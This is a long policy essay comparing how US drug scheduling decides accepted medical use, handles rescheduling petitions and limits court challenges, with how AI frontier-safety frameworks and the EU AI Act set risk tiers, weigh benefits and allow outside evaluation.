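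The main argument against numerical risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Aviation engineers can draw on decades of flights and failures, while AI developers have little comparable data on catastrophes. A strict limit would also reward a company for producing a low estimate, which an outsider would struggle to prove wrong. Setting a limit also requires value judgments about how to trade harms against benefits, how much a company should have to spend on reducing risk, and what to do when the estimates are uncertain. These questions closely resemble the ones the DEA's lawyer listed in the 1970s.

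Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company first decides what level of risk is acceptable. It would then work out how a model could lead to harm, and use this to identify the capabilities at which the risk would pass that level and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the thresholds that staff test for day to day. The company would consider the risk estimates in its decision without relying on them alone, and could give them more weight as they improve. Koessler and colleagues would like companies to start experimenting, but they think regulators are the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

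OpenAI's framework defines how bad an outcome must be to count as severe harm, without specifying how likely it must be. Readers can tell from this definition what kind of disaster OpenAI wants to prevent, but not whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would be acceptable.

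## Deciding what counts as legitimate use

Fentanyl is in a less restrictive schedule than heroin mainly because doctors prescribe it. The CSA's term for this is "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". Congress hasn't changed that wording since 1970, but federal officials have applied it using four different tests, and marijuana passes only the fourth.

| Test | What a drug needs | Marijuana | What happened to the test |
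|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval (1982) | FDA permission for sale across state lines | Fail: the FDA has never approved the plant | An appeals court rejected it in 1987 |
| Eight-part test (1988) | Known chemistry, successful trials, general availability, and recognition and use by doctors | Fail | An appeals court sent it back in 1991 |
| Five-part test (1992) | Reproducible chemistry, safety studies, controlled trials, expert acceptance and widely available evidence | Fail on all five parts | An appeals court upheld it in 1994, but the Justice Department called it too narrow in 2024 |
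| Two-part test (2023) | Widespread use under state medical programs, and some credible scientific support | Pass for pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illness | The Justice Department accepted it in 2024 |

### From FDA approval to controlled trials

Under the earliest of these tests, a drug had an accepted medical use only if the FDA had approved it for sale across state lines. According to Kreit, the FDA proposed this reading in 1982, arguing that a use could hardly count as accepted if it became illegal whenever interstate commerce was involved. The agency also argued that without the data companies submit for approval, officials had no basis for judging whether the use met medical standards.

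Lester Grinspoon, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, challenged this test over MDMA. He wanted to study the drug's use in therapy and opposed the DEA's plan to put it in Schedule I. An administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence for an agency, recommended Schedule III after 33 witnesses testified. The head of the DEA overruled the judge, partly because the FDA hadn't approved MDMA.

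The First Circuit rejected the approval test in *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987). The FDA can refuse an application on any of seven grounds, and some of these, such as missing patent information or a misleading label, have nothing to do with whether a drug works. A drug may also lack approval because nobody applied. No company could patent MDMA, so none had a commercial reason to seek approval. A drug made and used entirely within one state might not need approval for interstate sale.

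The judges added that the test would make the hearing pointless, since no witness could change the lack of FDA approval. Congress had given that lack special weight in two situations, emergency scheduling and the control of close chemical copies of scheduled drugs, and the judges inferred that it hadn't wanted to do the same in ordinary cases. In their view, FDA approval is sufficient but not necessary to show an accepted medical use.

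Grinspoon argued that the opinion of the medical community should decide what the words mean, and officials of the DEA's predecessor agency had told Congress much the same in 1970. The court gave the officials' testimony little weight and left the DEA to write a new definition instead of supplying one itself.

In 1988 the DEA produced a list of eight characteristics and used it to put MDMA back in Schedule I. In plain words, a drug with an accepted medical use would have:

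1. a chemistry that scientists have worked out and agree on;
2. known effects and toxicity in animals;
3. clinical trials showing that it works in people;
4. general availability, along with information about it;
5. a place in standard drug references, journals or textbooks;
6. specific uses in treating recognized disorders;
7. recognition by doctors' organizations;
8. recognition and use by a substantial share of American doctors.

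Marijuana failed this test too. An administrative law judge had found that a "respectable minority" of doctors accepted marijuana as a treatment for some illnesses, and had considered that sufficient. The head of the DEA called the judge's standard "preposterous".

In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991), the D.C. Circuit accepted most of the DEA's approach to defining "currently accepted medical use." Congress had left the phrase undefined, so the judges had to accept any reasonable definition, and they regarded the choice between scientific data and doctors' anecdotes as a policy judgment. They suggested, however, that the DEA's position would be weaker if virtually all American doctors were calling for medical marijuana.

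But items 4, 5 and 8 troubled the judges. One purpose of Schedule I is to stop doctors from getting a drug too easily, so they could not see how any Schedule I drug could be generally available or in general use. They suspected that the drug references in item 5 raised the same problem, because a drug that few doctors prescribe may not be listed there. The court sent the case back and told the DEA to explain how it had used these items.

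The DEA replied in 1992 with five requirements, all of which a drug without FDA approval has to meet. Scientists must know the drug's chemistry and be able to reproduce it. There must be adequate safety studies and "adequate and well-controlled studies" proving that the drug works. Qualified experts must accept the drug, and the scientific evidence must be widely available. The DEA no longer required that the drug itself be widely available or that a substantial share of doctors use it.

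The DEA's *Marijuana Scheduling Petition; Denial of Petition; Remand*, the order that introduced this test, also reviews the evidence on marijuana in detail. Supporters had cited three studies on nausea in cancer patients. One tested pure THC instead of marijuana, another combined the two, so nobody could tell which had helped, and the third found THC more effective than marijuana. For glaucoma, three studies found that heavy doses briefly lowered eye pressure, but none showed that marijuana preserved sight.

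The head of the DEA also dismissed evidence from the state programs that had supplied marijuana to cancer and glaucoma patients in the 1970s and 1980s, because the patients had also taken their regular medicines and the programs hadn't measured the results scientifically. He gave no weight to patients' own accounts, because people who expect a drug to help often feel better, and a drug that causes euphoria can make sick people think they have improved.

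Any drug reviewer might raise most of these objections, and the point about patients taking two treatments at once is hard to answer. The requirement for reproducible chemistry is different because better research may never satisfy it. The CSA defines marijuana as the plant, and the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain. According to Pharmacy Times, HHS concluded in a later review that marijuana failed this requirement because nobody had completed a scientific analysis of its 483 known components. Kreit argues that the plant as a whole will never meet the requirement.

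The courts nevertheless left the five-part test in place. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1994), the D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider whether the DEA had misread the statute because the 1991 decision had already dealt with that question. The court also thought it reasonable to prefer rigorous scientific proof to anecdotes, even those from respected physicians. The D.C. Circuit (2013) deferred to the DEA again and found substantial evidence for the agency's conclusion that adequate and well-controlled studies of marijuana did not exist. The D.C. Circuit (2018) denied another petition that challenged the test.

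In practice the DEA had nearly restored the rule it lost in 1987, because a sponsor that can produce controlled trials proving a drug's safety and efficacy has done most of the work of getting FDA approval. Only a handful of drugs have ever moved from Schedule I to a lower schedule, and usually only a particular patented product moved.

### A test based on medical practice

HHS used the DEA's test in its earlier reviews of marijuana. In 2023 it added a second test for accepted medical use, which a drug could pass without passing the DEA's.

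Officials first look at medical practice, where licensed health practitioners must be using the drug widely under state-authorized programs. HHS considers how many practitioners have clinical experience with at least one medical use, how many of the bodies that regulate medicine recognize such a use, and whether the experience is long and broad enough to help evaluate the drug.

If the drug passes this part, officials look for credible scientific support for at least one of the uses. Support can include recommendations from medical societies and favorable studies in peer-reviewed journals, even studies that fall short of the FDA's standard for approval. Negative studies, unfavorable recommendations and unacceptable safety risks count against the drug.

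By HHS's count, states had authorized more than 30,000 practitioners to recommend marijuana to over six million patients, for at least 15 conditions. The FDA reviewed the seven conditions it expected to have the best evidence. It found credible support for three: pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illnesses such as AIDS. The evidence on anxiety, epilepsy, inflammatory bowel disease and post-traumatic stress disorder appeared inconclusive.

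The Attorney General asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether this test was good enough. Its opinion of April 2024 called the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow". Kreit summarizes its three reasons:

- The word "accepted" points to what doctors do and what their regulators allow, and the DEA's test leaves out both.
- Elsewhere in the CSA, Congress referred to the drug approval law by name when it wanted to rely on it.
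- The 1980s amendments on emergency scheduling and chemical copies exempted FDA-approved drugs, which suggests that approval and accepted use are different things.

The DEA was not persuaded, mainly because it thought the new test put too much weight on the decisions of states, whose lawmaking it considered less rigorous than federal rulemaking. The Attorney General adopted HHS's conclusion anyway when he proposed in 2024 to move marijuana to Schedule III.

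Opponents of rescheduling urged the DEA to keep its own test, according to *DEA's 5-Factor Test Makes Rescheduling Cannabis Impossible* in the trade magazine Cannabis Business Times. They argue in part that HHS built its test around one drug. Robert Mikos, a Vanderbilt University law professor who also criticizes the DEA's test, thinks marijuana is probably the only drug that could pass HHS's test. Forty states had medical marijuana laws by June 2025, and no other Schedule I drug has similar laws.

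Psilocybin, the active compound in some hallucinogenic mushrooms, would have a hard time passing the test. Oregon licenses centers where adults can take psilocybin under supervision, but the supervisors don't have to be health practitioners, so their experience would probably not count. New Mexico passed a law for a medical psilocybin program in 2025, but a program in one state is far from widespread use.

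The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that HHS was wrong about marijuana, because a test can be general even if only one drug currently meets it. The more serious problem is that the test favors drugs supplied in violation of federal law. In 1991, the D.C. Circuit doubted that a Schedule I drug could ever be in general medical use. Marijuana came into such use because states set up a supply that federal law prohibited. A drug whose supporters obeyed federal law and waited for permission would have no such record of medical use.

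### A low-risk drug with no accepted use

The definition of medical use matters because the DEA puts every controlled drug without an accepted use in Schedule I, however low its potential for abuse. The agency reasons that all the other schedules require an accepted use. Suppose a new sedative is mildly habit-forming and no doctor uses it. It doesn't meet the abuse criterion for Schedule I or the medical criterion for Schedule V, so officials have to set aside one of the criteria to schedule it, and the DEA always sets aside the one on abuse.

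The Act's safety requirement provides little protection either. In 1992 the DEA decided that safety was not a separate question, because experts can judge whether a drug is safe enough only by comparing its risks with its benefits. A drug with no accepted medical use therefore lacks accepted safety. Together, the two rules let the finding on medical use decide the matter, even though the Act lists three findings.

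Mikos argues against this in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (2024). Lawrence and Pozen (2026) write in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* that he wants the DEA to stop insisting on Schedule I for every drug without an "accepted medical use", however the agency defines that phrase, and to be more flexible. He also thinks the DEA's rule has led officials and lawyers to spend far too much effort on what the phrase means.

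A 1977 court decision gives this view some support. In a case brought by the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws, the D.C. Circuit said that a drug's lack of accepted medical use did not seem to make placement in Schedule I inevitable. The judges thought officials should balance medical use against other considerations.

Under Mikos's approach, the choice between the five-part and two-part tests would matter much less. HHS could have concluded that marijuana does less harm than heroin and recommended a lower schedule, without first deciding whether doctors accept marijuana as a medicine. But Schedules II to V are built around prescriptions. Putting a drug that no doctor uses into Schedule IV would reduce the controls on research, but it would also suggest a medical role that the drug doesn't have.

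### What Congress had in mind in 1970

The DEA defended its five-part test partly by arguing that Congress had spent decades developing standards for medicines and was unlikely to have created a completely new one for the CSA. Kreit makes two historical arguments against this.

The version of the bill that the Senate passed in January 1970 required a drug in Schedule III to have a "well documented and approved medical use". In April an official in the Nixon administration suggested replacing "well documented and approved" with "currently accepted", and the House bill introduced in May contained the change. Kreit infers that Congress considered requiring approval and chose a less demanding standard.

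The inference is reasonable but not very strong. Nobody recorded a reason for the change, and in a memo that month the official described most of his proposed edits as technical. The Senate's text already used "currently accepted" for Schedule IV. The official may have meant to lower the standard for Schedule III, or only to make the schedules match.

Kreit's other argument is that Congress could hardly have intended the words "currently accepted" to adopt a settled rule on controlled trials, because no such rule existed when it chose them. Since 1962, the drug approval law had required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" as proof that a drug works, but it did not explain in detail what these were. The FDA first spelled out its demand for controlled clinical trials in a regulation of May 1970, when the CSA was already well on its way through Congress. Drug companies disputed the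 regulation until a Supreme Court decision in 1973.

This is good evidence against the DEA's version of history, though it doesn't show what Congress meant instead. A defender of the DEA could reply that the 1962 phrase was already law, and that a federal appeals court held in early 1970 that wide acceptance by doctors did not by itself prove a drug effective. But that case was about the approval law, and Congress could have copied the phrase or referred to it if it had wanted the same standard in the CSA. Kreit claims only that the best reading of the statute is probably closer to HHS's test than to the DEA's.

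For decades such arguments had little chance in court because the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished that doctrine, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, but the First Circuit observed in 1987 that the CSA expressly authorizes the Attorney General only to make findings under the criteria, not to define them.

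The change doesn't clearly favor either side. Deference no longer protects the DEA's five-part test or HHS's two-part test. After the ruling, one cannabis lawyer said he thought rescheduling was gone along with *Chevron*. Mikos is less worried about lawsuits from opponents because he doubts they could show the personal injury that federal courts require to hear a challenge.

Judges still defer to agencies on facts. In the MDMA case, Grinspoon disputed the DEA's scientific findings on abuse one by one, and the court accepted the agency's findings even though it might have preferred his interpretation if it had studied the evidence afresh. *Loper Bright* also did not overturn earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, so the D.C. Circuit may still feel bound by its approval of the five-part test, though other courts are freer to disagree.

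### How Schedule I limits the evidence for leaving it

Whichever test applies, it requires evidence, and Schedule I makes that evidence harder to produce. Grinspoon listed the obstacles for the First Circuit. A researcher needs the FDA's approval for the study and a special registration from the DEA. Reporting and security rules are stricter than for other schedules, and the paperwork causes delays. Volunteers may be reluctant to take a drug with a Schedule I reputation, and university ethics boards may be reluctant to let them.

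The judges agreed that Schedule I would impede his research, but held that the DEA didn't have to consider this. They read the law as showing that Congress had already weighed the harm to research and chosen to apply Schedule I controls to any drug that met the criteria. Four years later, the D.C. Circuit relied on the same obstacles when it questioned the eight-part test. Together, the rulings allow the DEA to make evidence difficult to obtain, but not to demand evidence that Schedule I makes impossible to obtain. Controlled trials are difficult but possible, which helps explain why the requirement for them survived.

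Funding is a further obstacle. A randomized trial takes several years, and drug companies will pay for one if they expect to sell a patented product, but they have little reason to do so for a plant or an old compound. A new, unscheduled drug is also exempt from the Schedule I rules, so a company can often study an unfamiliar chemical more easily than a university can study marijuana.

Marijuana researchers also had a supply problem. From 1968 until 2021, their only lawful domestic source was the University of Mississippi, which held a federal contract. Researchers complained that its marijuana was weaker than what people bought and differed in other ways, so even a well-run trial might reveal little about the marijuana patients were using.

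In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to become a second grower of marijuana for research. An administrative law judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA refused in 2009. The Drug Policy Alliance and MAPS, two groups that campaign for changes in drug law, count this among three cases in which the head of the DEA overruled such a judge. They accuse the agency of creating a "Catch-22" by citing a lack of evidence for rescheduling while obstructing research. MAPS, which had backed Craker's application, had a stake in the dispute. The DEA announced in 2016 that it would license more growers and registered the first new ones in 2021.

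Congress removed some of the obstacles in December 2022 with the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act. The DEA now has 60 days to approve a complete application for marijuana research or ask for more information, and the Attorney General must check every year that researchers have an adequate supply. The law covers only marijuana and cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound from the same plant. In 2025 Congress created a shorter registration process for some research on any Schedule I drug, mainly studies with federal funding or FDA clearance.

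A Schedule I drug can reach an FDA decision, but the process can take decades, as it did for MDMA. The DEA first put MDMA in Schedule I in 1985. MAPS, a nonprofit, spent decades raising money for trials in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. In the two final-stage trials, which had about 200 participants in total, patients who took MDMA during therapy improved more than those who took a placebo during therapy. But most participants could tell which group they were in, so their expectations may have affected the results. The FDA declined to approve the treatment in August 2024 and asked for another trial.

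Psilocybin has attracted more commercial money. In June 2025, Compass Pathways reported on a final-stage trial in 258 people whose depression had not responded to other treatment. After six weeks, patients who had taken a single dose scored 3.6 points better than the placebo group on a 60-point depression scale. The company uses its own patented synthetic version of the compound. If the FDA approves such a product, the DEA will have to move the product out of Schedule I, but it could leave psilocybin itself there. It did the same with THC in 1986, when it moved only an FDA-approved capsule.

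The trap affects some drugs much more than others, depending mainly on whether a company can own the result. A drug can stay in Schedule I for decades because nobody has a reason to pay for the evidence, and its legal status will look the same as that of a drug that failed its trials.

### Where benefits enter the AI frameworks

None of the AI frameworks has a counterpart to accepted medical use, since their tiers depend on measures such as capability, compute and revenue. If two models have the same dangerous abilities, one that helps cure diseases does not get a lower tier than one that nobody finds useful.

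A model's benefits are considered later, if at all. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover them, so its executives consider them when deciding whether to go ahead. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to show that a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and Google DeepMind's pre-release review concerns the safety case. The European and state laws impose duties on developers but don't require anyone to weigh a model's benefits before release.

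The exemptions Anthropic gives vetted users are closer to a medical prescription. A biologist with a legitimate purpose may get an answer that the company's classifiers would block for everyone else. The company judges the value of a particular person's use, a finer distinction than the CSA makes when it sorts whole drugs by whether they have any accepted use.

Keeping benefits out of AI risk tiers avoids the worst problem in drug scheduling. Under the DEA's rule, a dispute about medical usefulness could keep marijuana in the same class as heroin, whatever the evidence on harm. If AI tiers exclude benefits, a company can't argue for a lower danger rating because customers like its model, nor can critics argue for a higher one because they think the model is useless.

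But the separation also means that the company doesn't have to convince anyone outside it of the benefits it claims. The DEA had reason to be cautious, because the public would blame it if a drug it had moved out of Schedule I did serious harm. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since they earn money from the models they decide to release.

The drug-scheduling tests suggest how demanding the proof could be. If a company said its new model sped up vaccine research enough to justify some added risk, the DEA's standard would require a controlled trial in which some laboratories used the model and similar ones didn't. HHS's standard would accept wide use by qualified scientists and a few credible studies. The trial would be more convincing, but the company would probably have replaced the model before the trial ended. Wide use is quicker to show, but it can reflect fashion or marketing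 as well as real value.

### Access to the strongest models

A high AI tier doesn't usually prevent evidence of benefits from accumulating the way Schedule I does, because it doesn't ban ordinary use. Once the company has adequate safeguards, people can use a model rated High, and evidence of its everyday benefits builds up quickly. The comparison fits better where a company withholds a model altogether, or where its safeguards block a whole subject. If a classifier blocks most questions about viruses, a survey of what virologists achieve with the model will understate how useful it could be to them.

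Outside researchers have a harder time studying a model's risks than its benefits. To measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon, they need a version without the usual safeguards, and normally only the developer can supply one. Marijuana researchers were in a similar position when they had to get their material from one supplier in Mississippi. The AI developer also has a commercial interest in the result.

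Even tests of ordinary public models can break a company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they probed models for dangerous behavior or published what they found. Companies had written their terms to stop misuse, and a good-faith attack on a model can look just like a malicious one. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to suspend or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. They considered some companies' researcher access programs a poor substitute because the companies chose who could take part.

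Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss problems. With access to its inner workings, auditors can attack it more effectively, study how it produces its answers and retrain it to see what abilities appear. They can also design better tests if they know how the company trained it.

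Both papers are from 2024, before the current models and frameworks. They give good reasons to think that limits on access hamper outside research, but they don't show how much, because it's hard to count studies that researchers never started.

Developers have a better reason for caution than the DEA had with marijuana. Losing a few grams of the drug does little harm, but if a researcher loses a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can get them back. That is a reason to keep the weights on the company's own computers, where auditors can still examine a model closely without taking a copy. It is a much weaker reason to refuse researchers an account or stop them from publishing.

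The DEA now has 60 days to respond to a marijuana researcher's application, and the researcher can challenge a refusal in court. An AI researcher whom a company turns away generally has no such deadline or right to challenge. Because AI risk tiers don't depend on usefulness, a lack of outside research can't keep a model in a high tier the way it can keep a drug in Schedule I. But it leaves the developer's rating largely unchecked, and outsiders will find it as hard to show that the rating is too low as to show that it is too high.

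## Who may ask for a change of tier

Anyone who thinks a drug is in the wrong schedule can ask the government to move it, and the government has to reply. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the process can start with the Attorney General, HHS or a petition from "any interested party". The Act doesn't define that term. A petition can ask for a stricter schedule or a looser one.

The president isn't on the list, but the Attorney General and the health secretary both work for him. As Kreit recounts, President Biden told them in October 2022 to review marijuana's schedule. HHS made its recommendation in under eleven months, and the Justice Department proposed Schedule III about nineteen months after his instruction, while petitioners have waited much longer.

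### From filing to final order

The eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of its food and drug regulations, sets out the steps:

1. **Filing.** The petitioner sends the DEA five copies of a petition. It must contain the exact wording of the proposed rule and the reasons for it, including a summary of the medical or scientific evidence the petitioner knows of.
2. **Acceptance.** The DEA accepts the petition or explains why it won't. It can turn away a petition that is incomplete or unclear, and the petitioner can then correct it.
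3. **Early denial.** The DEA can deny an accepted petition if it finds the petitioner's grounds too weak to justify starting proceedings.
4. **Referral.** Before it starts proceedings, the DEA gathers data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation.
5. **Proposal.** If the evidence supports a change, the DEA publishes a proposed rule.
6. **Hearing.** Anyone interested has 30 days to request a hearing, and the DEA can also invite written comments.
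7. **Final order.** The DEA publishes its decision, with findings of fact and conclusions of law.

A petition can stall at almost any of these steps. The DEA has "a reasonable period of time" to accept a petition and another to deny it. HHS has "a reasonable time" to write its evaluation, and the final order is due "as soon as practicable" after the hearing record is complete. The fixed deadlines mostly apply to people outside the agencies. Members of the public have 30 days to request a hearing, and petitioners have 30 days to challenge a denial in court.

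The government has a firm deadline of 90 days to schedule a newly approved medicine, so a drug company with a product ready to sell knows roughly when it will have an answer. A petitioner doesn't. The petitioner's main remedy is to ask a court to order a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed, and even if the court agrees, the agency may still deny the petition.

### The petition of 1972

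On May 18, 1972, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) and two other parties asked the government to remove marijuana from the schedules or move it to Schedule V. According to the D.C. Circuit's *National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1977), the DEA's predecessor refused that September to accept the petition for filing. Its director argued that either change would violate the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty.

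The court reversed the director in January 1974. An agency can refuse to file a petition that breaks a clear procedural rule, but the director had refused this one because he decided the petitioners were wrong about the treaty. He should have considered the petition and then denied it on that ground.

The DEA then held a three-day hearing on the treaty alone in January 1975. The administrative law judge found that the treaty allowed the government to move the flowering tops and resin to Schedule II and the separated leaves to Schedule V, and didn't require it to control the seeds at all. The DEA's acting head accepted that the treaty left some room for rescheduling but denied the petition "in all respects". He relied on a one-page letter from a health official stating that marijuana had no accepted medical use. The acting head thought this kept marijuana in Schedule I, whatever scientific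 evidence the petitioners might produce.

In 1977 the court rejected that shortcut too. The official had written to a DEA lawyer without giving any basis for his conclusions, and his letter could not replace the full evaluation that Congress required from the health department. The petition was five years old by then, and the DEA had still not properly referred it.

The court also held that the Attorney General can rely on the treaty only to set the loosest schedule it permits. For stricter control, he has to go through the usual evaluation and hearing. The Justice Department's April 2026 order on medical marijuana relied on the same treaty provision to skip the HHS evaluation, and Kreit thinks the order appears to conflict with the 1977 decision.

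The case returned to the court in 1980. Hearings on the medical evidence began only in 1986, fourteen years after the petition was filed. By then the petitioners wanted Schedule II, so that doctors could prescribe marijuana. In September 1988 the administrative law judge, Francis Young, recommended the move, and in December 1989 the head of the DEA refused. The D.C. Circuit observed in 1991 that he had used his power to overrule the judge "with a vengeance", and sent the case back for the DEA to explain his test for accepted medical use. His successor denied the petition again in March 1992.

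The D.C. Circuit ended the matter on February 18, 1994, in *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Admin*, when the petition was before it for the fifth time. The DEA had published its eight-part test for medical use 17 days after the evidence closed, and the petitioners complained that they had presented their case without knowing what they had to prove. The court held that they hadn't shown that earlier notice would have helped them. It also held that an agency isn't necessarily biased just because a court has had to send a case back several times.

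The petition had lasted 21 years and nine months. The parties spent much of that time disputing whether the DEA had to accept it, what the treaty allowed and whether to consult the health department. The judge who finally heard the medical evidence took about two years.

### The petitions that followed

The DEA has denied every later petition to move marijuana as a whole on which it has ruled. The best known are in this table with NORML's:

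| Filed | Petitioner | DEA's last denial | Wait | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | NORML and others | 1992 | Almost 20 years | Denial upheld in 1994 |
| 1995 | Jon Gettman, a former NORML director, and *High Times* magazine | 2001 | Almost 6 years | Case dismissed in 2002 |
| 2002 | Coalition for Rescheduling Cannabis | 2011 | Almost 9 years | Denial upheld in 2013 |
| 2009 | Bryan Krumm, a nurse practitioner | 2016 | Over 6 years | Denial upheld in 2018 |
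| 2011 | Governors of Rhode Island and Washington | 2016 | Almost 5 years | No ruling |

These petitioners waited about nine years on average for the DEA's final decision. HHS shared responsibility for the denials. It had advised keeping marijuana in Schedule I before the DEA (2001) denied the 1995 petition, and it gave the same advice on the next three petitions.

But only part of the delay came from waiting for HHS's advice. HHS sent its evaluation of the 2002 petition in December 2006, and the DEA took more than four years to act on it. The DEA denied the petition in 2011, shortly after the petitioners had asked the D.C. Circuit to order a decision.

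In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York heard a case from a group that included two seriously ill children who used marijuana as medicine. The court told them to petition the DEA before asking judges to change the drug's schedule. But it was "troubled" by the agency's record of delay, so it kept the case open so it could step in if the DEA was too slow. The plaintiffs chose not to petition, and the court dismissed the case in 2020.

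### What petitioners want

Advocacy groups such as NORML want a change in the law, but even a denial has some value to them, because the DEA must give its reasons in writing and a court can review them. Court rulings in 1974 and 1977 established that the agency must consider a petition and consult the health department, which helped later petitioners unconnected to NORML.

Patients have more immediate concerns. The children in the New York case said they couldn't take their medicine onto federal land or into states where it was illegal, and feared that their parents might face arrest. Physicians may want to prescribe a drug but can't while it is in Schedule I. Sunil Aggarwal, a palliative care doctor in Seattle, petitioned in 2022 to move psilocybin to Schedule II. The DEA refused within months, but a federal appeals court sent the case back in 2023 because the agency hadn't adequately explained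 its refusal.

The two governors who petitioned in 2011 ran states with medical marijuana laws. State officials were licensing conduct that remained a federal crime, and moving marijuana to Schedule II would have let the states supply patients through doctors and pharmacies.

A looser schedule can increase a company's sales. Unimed Pharmaceuticals petitioned in 1995 to move its THC capsule, Marinol, from Schedule II to Schedule III, where pharmacists can refill a prescription. The DEA agreed in 1999. Unimed had an approved product and trial data, which helps explain why its petition succeeded while petitions to reschedule the whole cannabis plant failed.

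Some petitioners ask for tighter control, as a physician did in 1999 for common painkillers containing hydrocodone. That request led to a stricter schedule fifteen years later. Such requests have less funding because a company rarely profits from tighter rules on its own drug, and the people whom those rules would save from addiction don't know in advance who they are.

### Measured delay in religious petitions

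Five marijuana petitions are a small sample, and each was unusually contentious. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has counted a different kind of petition to the DEA. Some religious groups use controlled drugs in their ceremonies, and they can ask for an exemption from the CSA. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) covers all 24 such requests from October 2015 to January 2024:

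| Outcome by January 2024 | Petitions |
|---|---|
| Granted | 0 |
| Denied | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 8 |
| Still pending | 14 |

The DEA took almost nine months to issue one denial and more than three years to issue the other. Three groups that wanted to use psilocybin withdrew their petitions after waiting between seven months and more than four years. The DEA instructs petitioners in its guidance not to use the drug while they wait, so a slow answer has the same effect on a law-abiding group as a refusal.

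The guidance also treats a petition as withdrawn if the petitioner doesn't answer a request for more information within 60 days, but it sets no deadline for the DEA. The Soul Quest Church petitioned in 2017 to use ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic tea, heard nothing for three years, and then sued. Shortly afterwards the DEA wrote to confirm that it had received the petition, which it later denied.

Religious petitions are an imperfect guide to rescheduling because DEA staff have to judge whether a belief is sincere and whether a particular group can store a drug safely, and they visit and interview the people involved. DEA officials also blamed some delays on petitioners who were hard to find or supplied too little information. Even so, 14 of the 24 cases were unresolved, which suggests that delays aren't limited to marijuana.

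The GAO recommended that the DEA set time frames for its decisions, and made three other recommendations on clearer guidance and progress updates. The DEA agreed with all four. It had started drafting a rule on these petitions in 2019, and Justice Department reviewers returned the draft with comments in February 2026. The GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

### Who can go to court

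It's easier to petition the DEA than to sue it. A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing. The government's decision must have caused that person a concrete injury, or be about to cause one, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. Strong disagreement with the decision doesn't count as an injury.

Gettman waited almost six years for the DEA to answer his petition to reschedule marijuana. In 2002, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal he had brought with *High Times* because neither had shown that marijuana's schedule injured them. As "interested" parties they could petition the DEA, but that didn't entitle them to a hearing in court.

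The next challenge had a stronger claim to standing. Advocacy organizations and several individuals brought *Americans for Safe Access v. Drug Enforcement Admin* (2013) in the D.C. Circuit. One of them, Michael Krawitz, was a veteran entitled to free government health care. Because marijuana was in Schedule I, government doctors wouldn't fill in the forms he needed for Oregon's medical marijuana program, and he had to pay a private doctor. Two of the three judges found that this expense gave him standing. He then lost on the merits, because the court asked only whether the DEA's decision was arbitrary, which is an easy test for an agency to pass.

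Someone harmed by a drug's schedule may still have to file their own petition before going to court. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit accepted that a group of researchers and veterans had standing to challenge the DEA's denial of another man's petition, but it rejected their challenge because they hadn't petitioned the DEA themselves.

People who oppose a looser schedule have a harder time establishing standing to sue. If marijuana moves to Schedule III, nobody has to use it, prescribe it or sell it. A parent who expects more teenagers to smoke can describe a real danger, but probably can't show that the new schedule will harm a particular child. In a similar case, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion had no standing to challenge the FDA's looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors didn't prescribe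 it, and the new rules didn't require them to do anything.

Some opponents of a looser schedule might be able to show the injury needed to sue. Courts often accept lost sales as an injury, so a company with a competing medicine would have a better chance than a campaign group. Otherwise, opponents can try to take part in the DEA's hearing, where the government selects the parties, or go to Congress. Courts are therefore more likely to review a schedule that is too strict than one that is too loose.

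### Who can ask about an AI model

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer can ask for a lower tier by contesting the systemic-risk label when it notifies the European Commission. The developer has to provide the evidence, and the model keeps the label if the Commission isn't convinced.

If the Commission placed a model in the class by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The wording of this right covers only models that the Commission designated, so Article 52 doesn't expressly offer a second chance to a company whose model entered the class because of its compute and whose first arguments failed.

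The six-month waiting period prevents a company from sending in the same request every week. The CSA doesn't prevent this, and the D.C. Circuit noted in 1977 that a petitioner can apparently file at any time. But six months is a long time for an AI company, which may have released a newer model before it can ask again about the old one. Article 52 also requires the Commission to take a reassessment request into account but sets no deadline for an answer.

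The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can press for a higher tier. Under Article 90, it can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can then investigate the model or place it in the class, but it doesn't have to.

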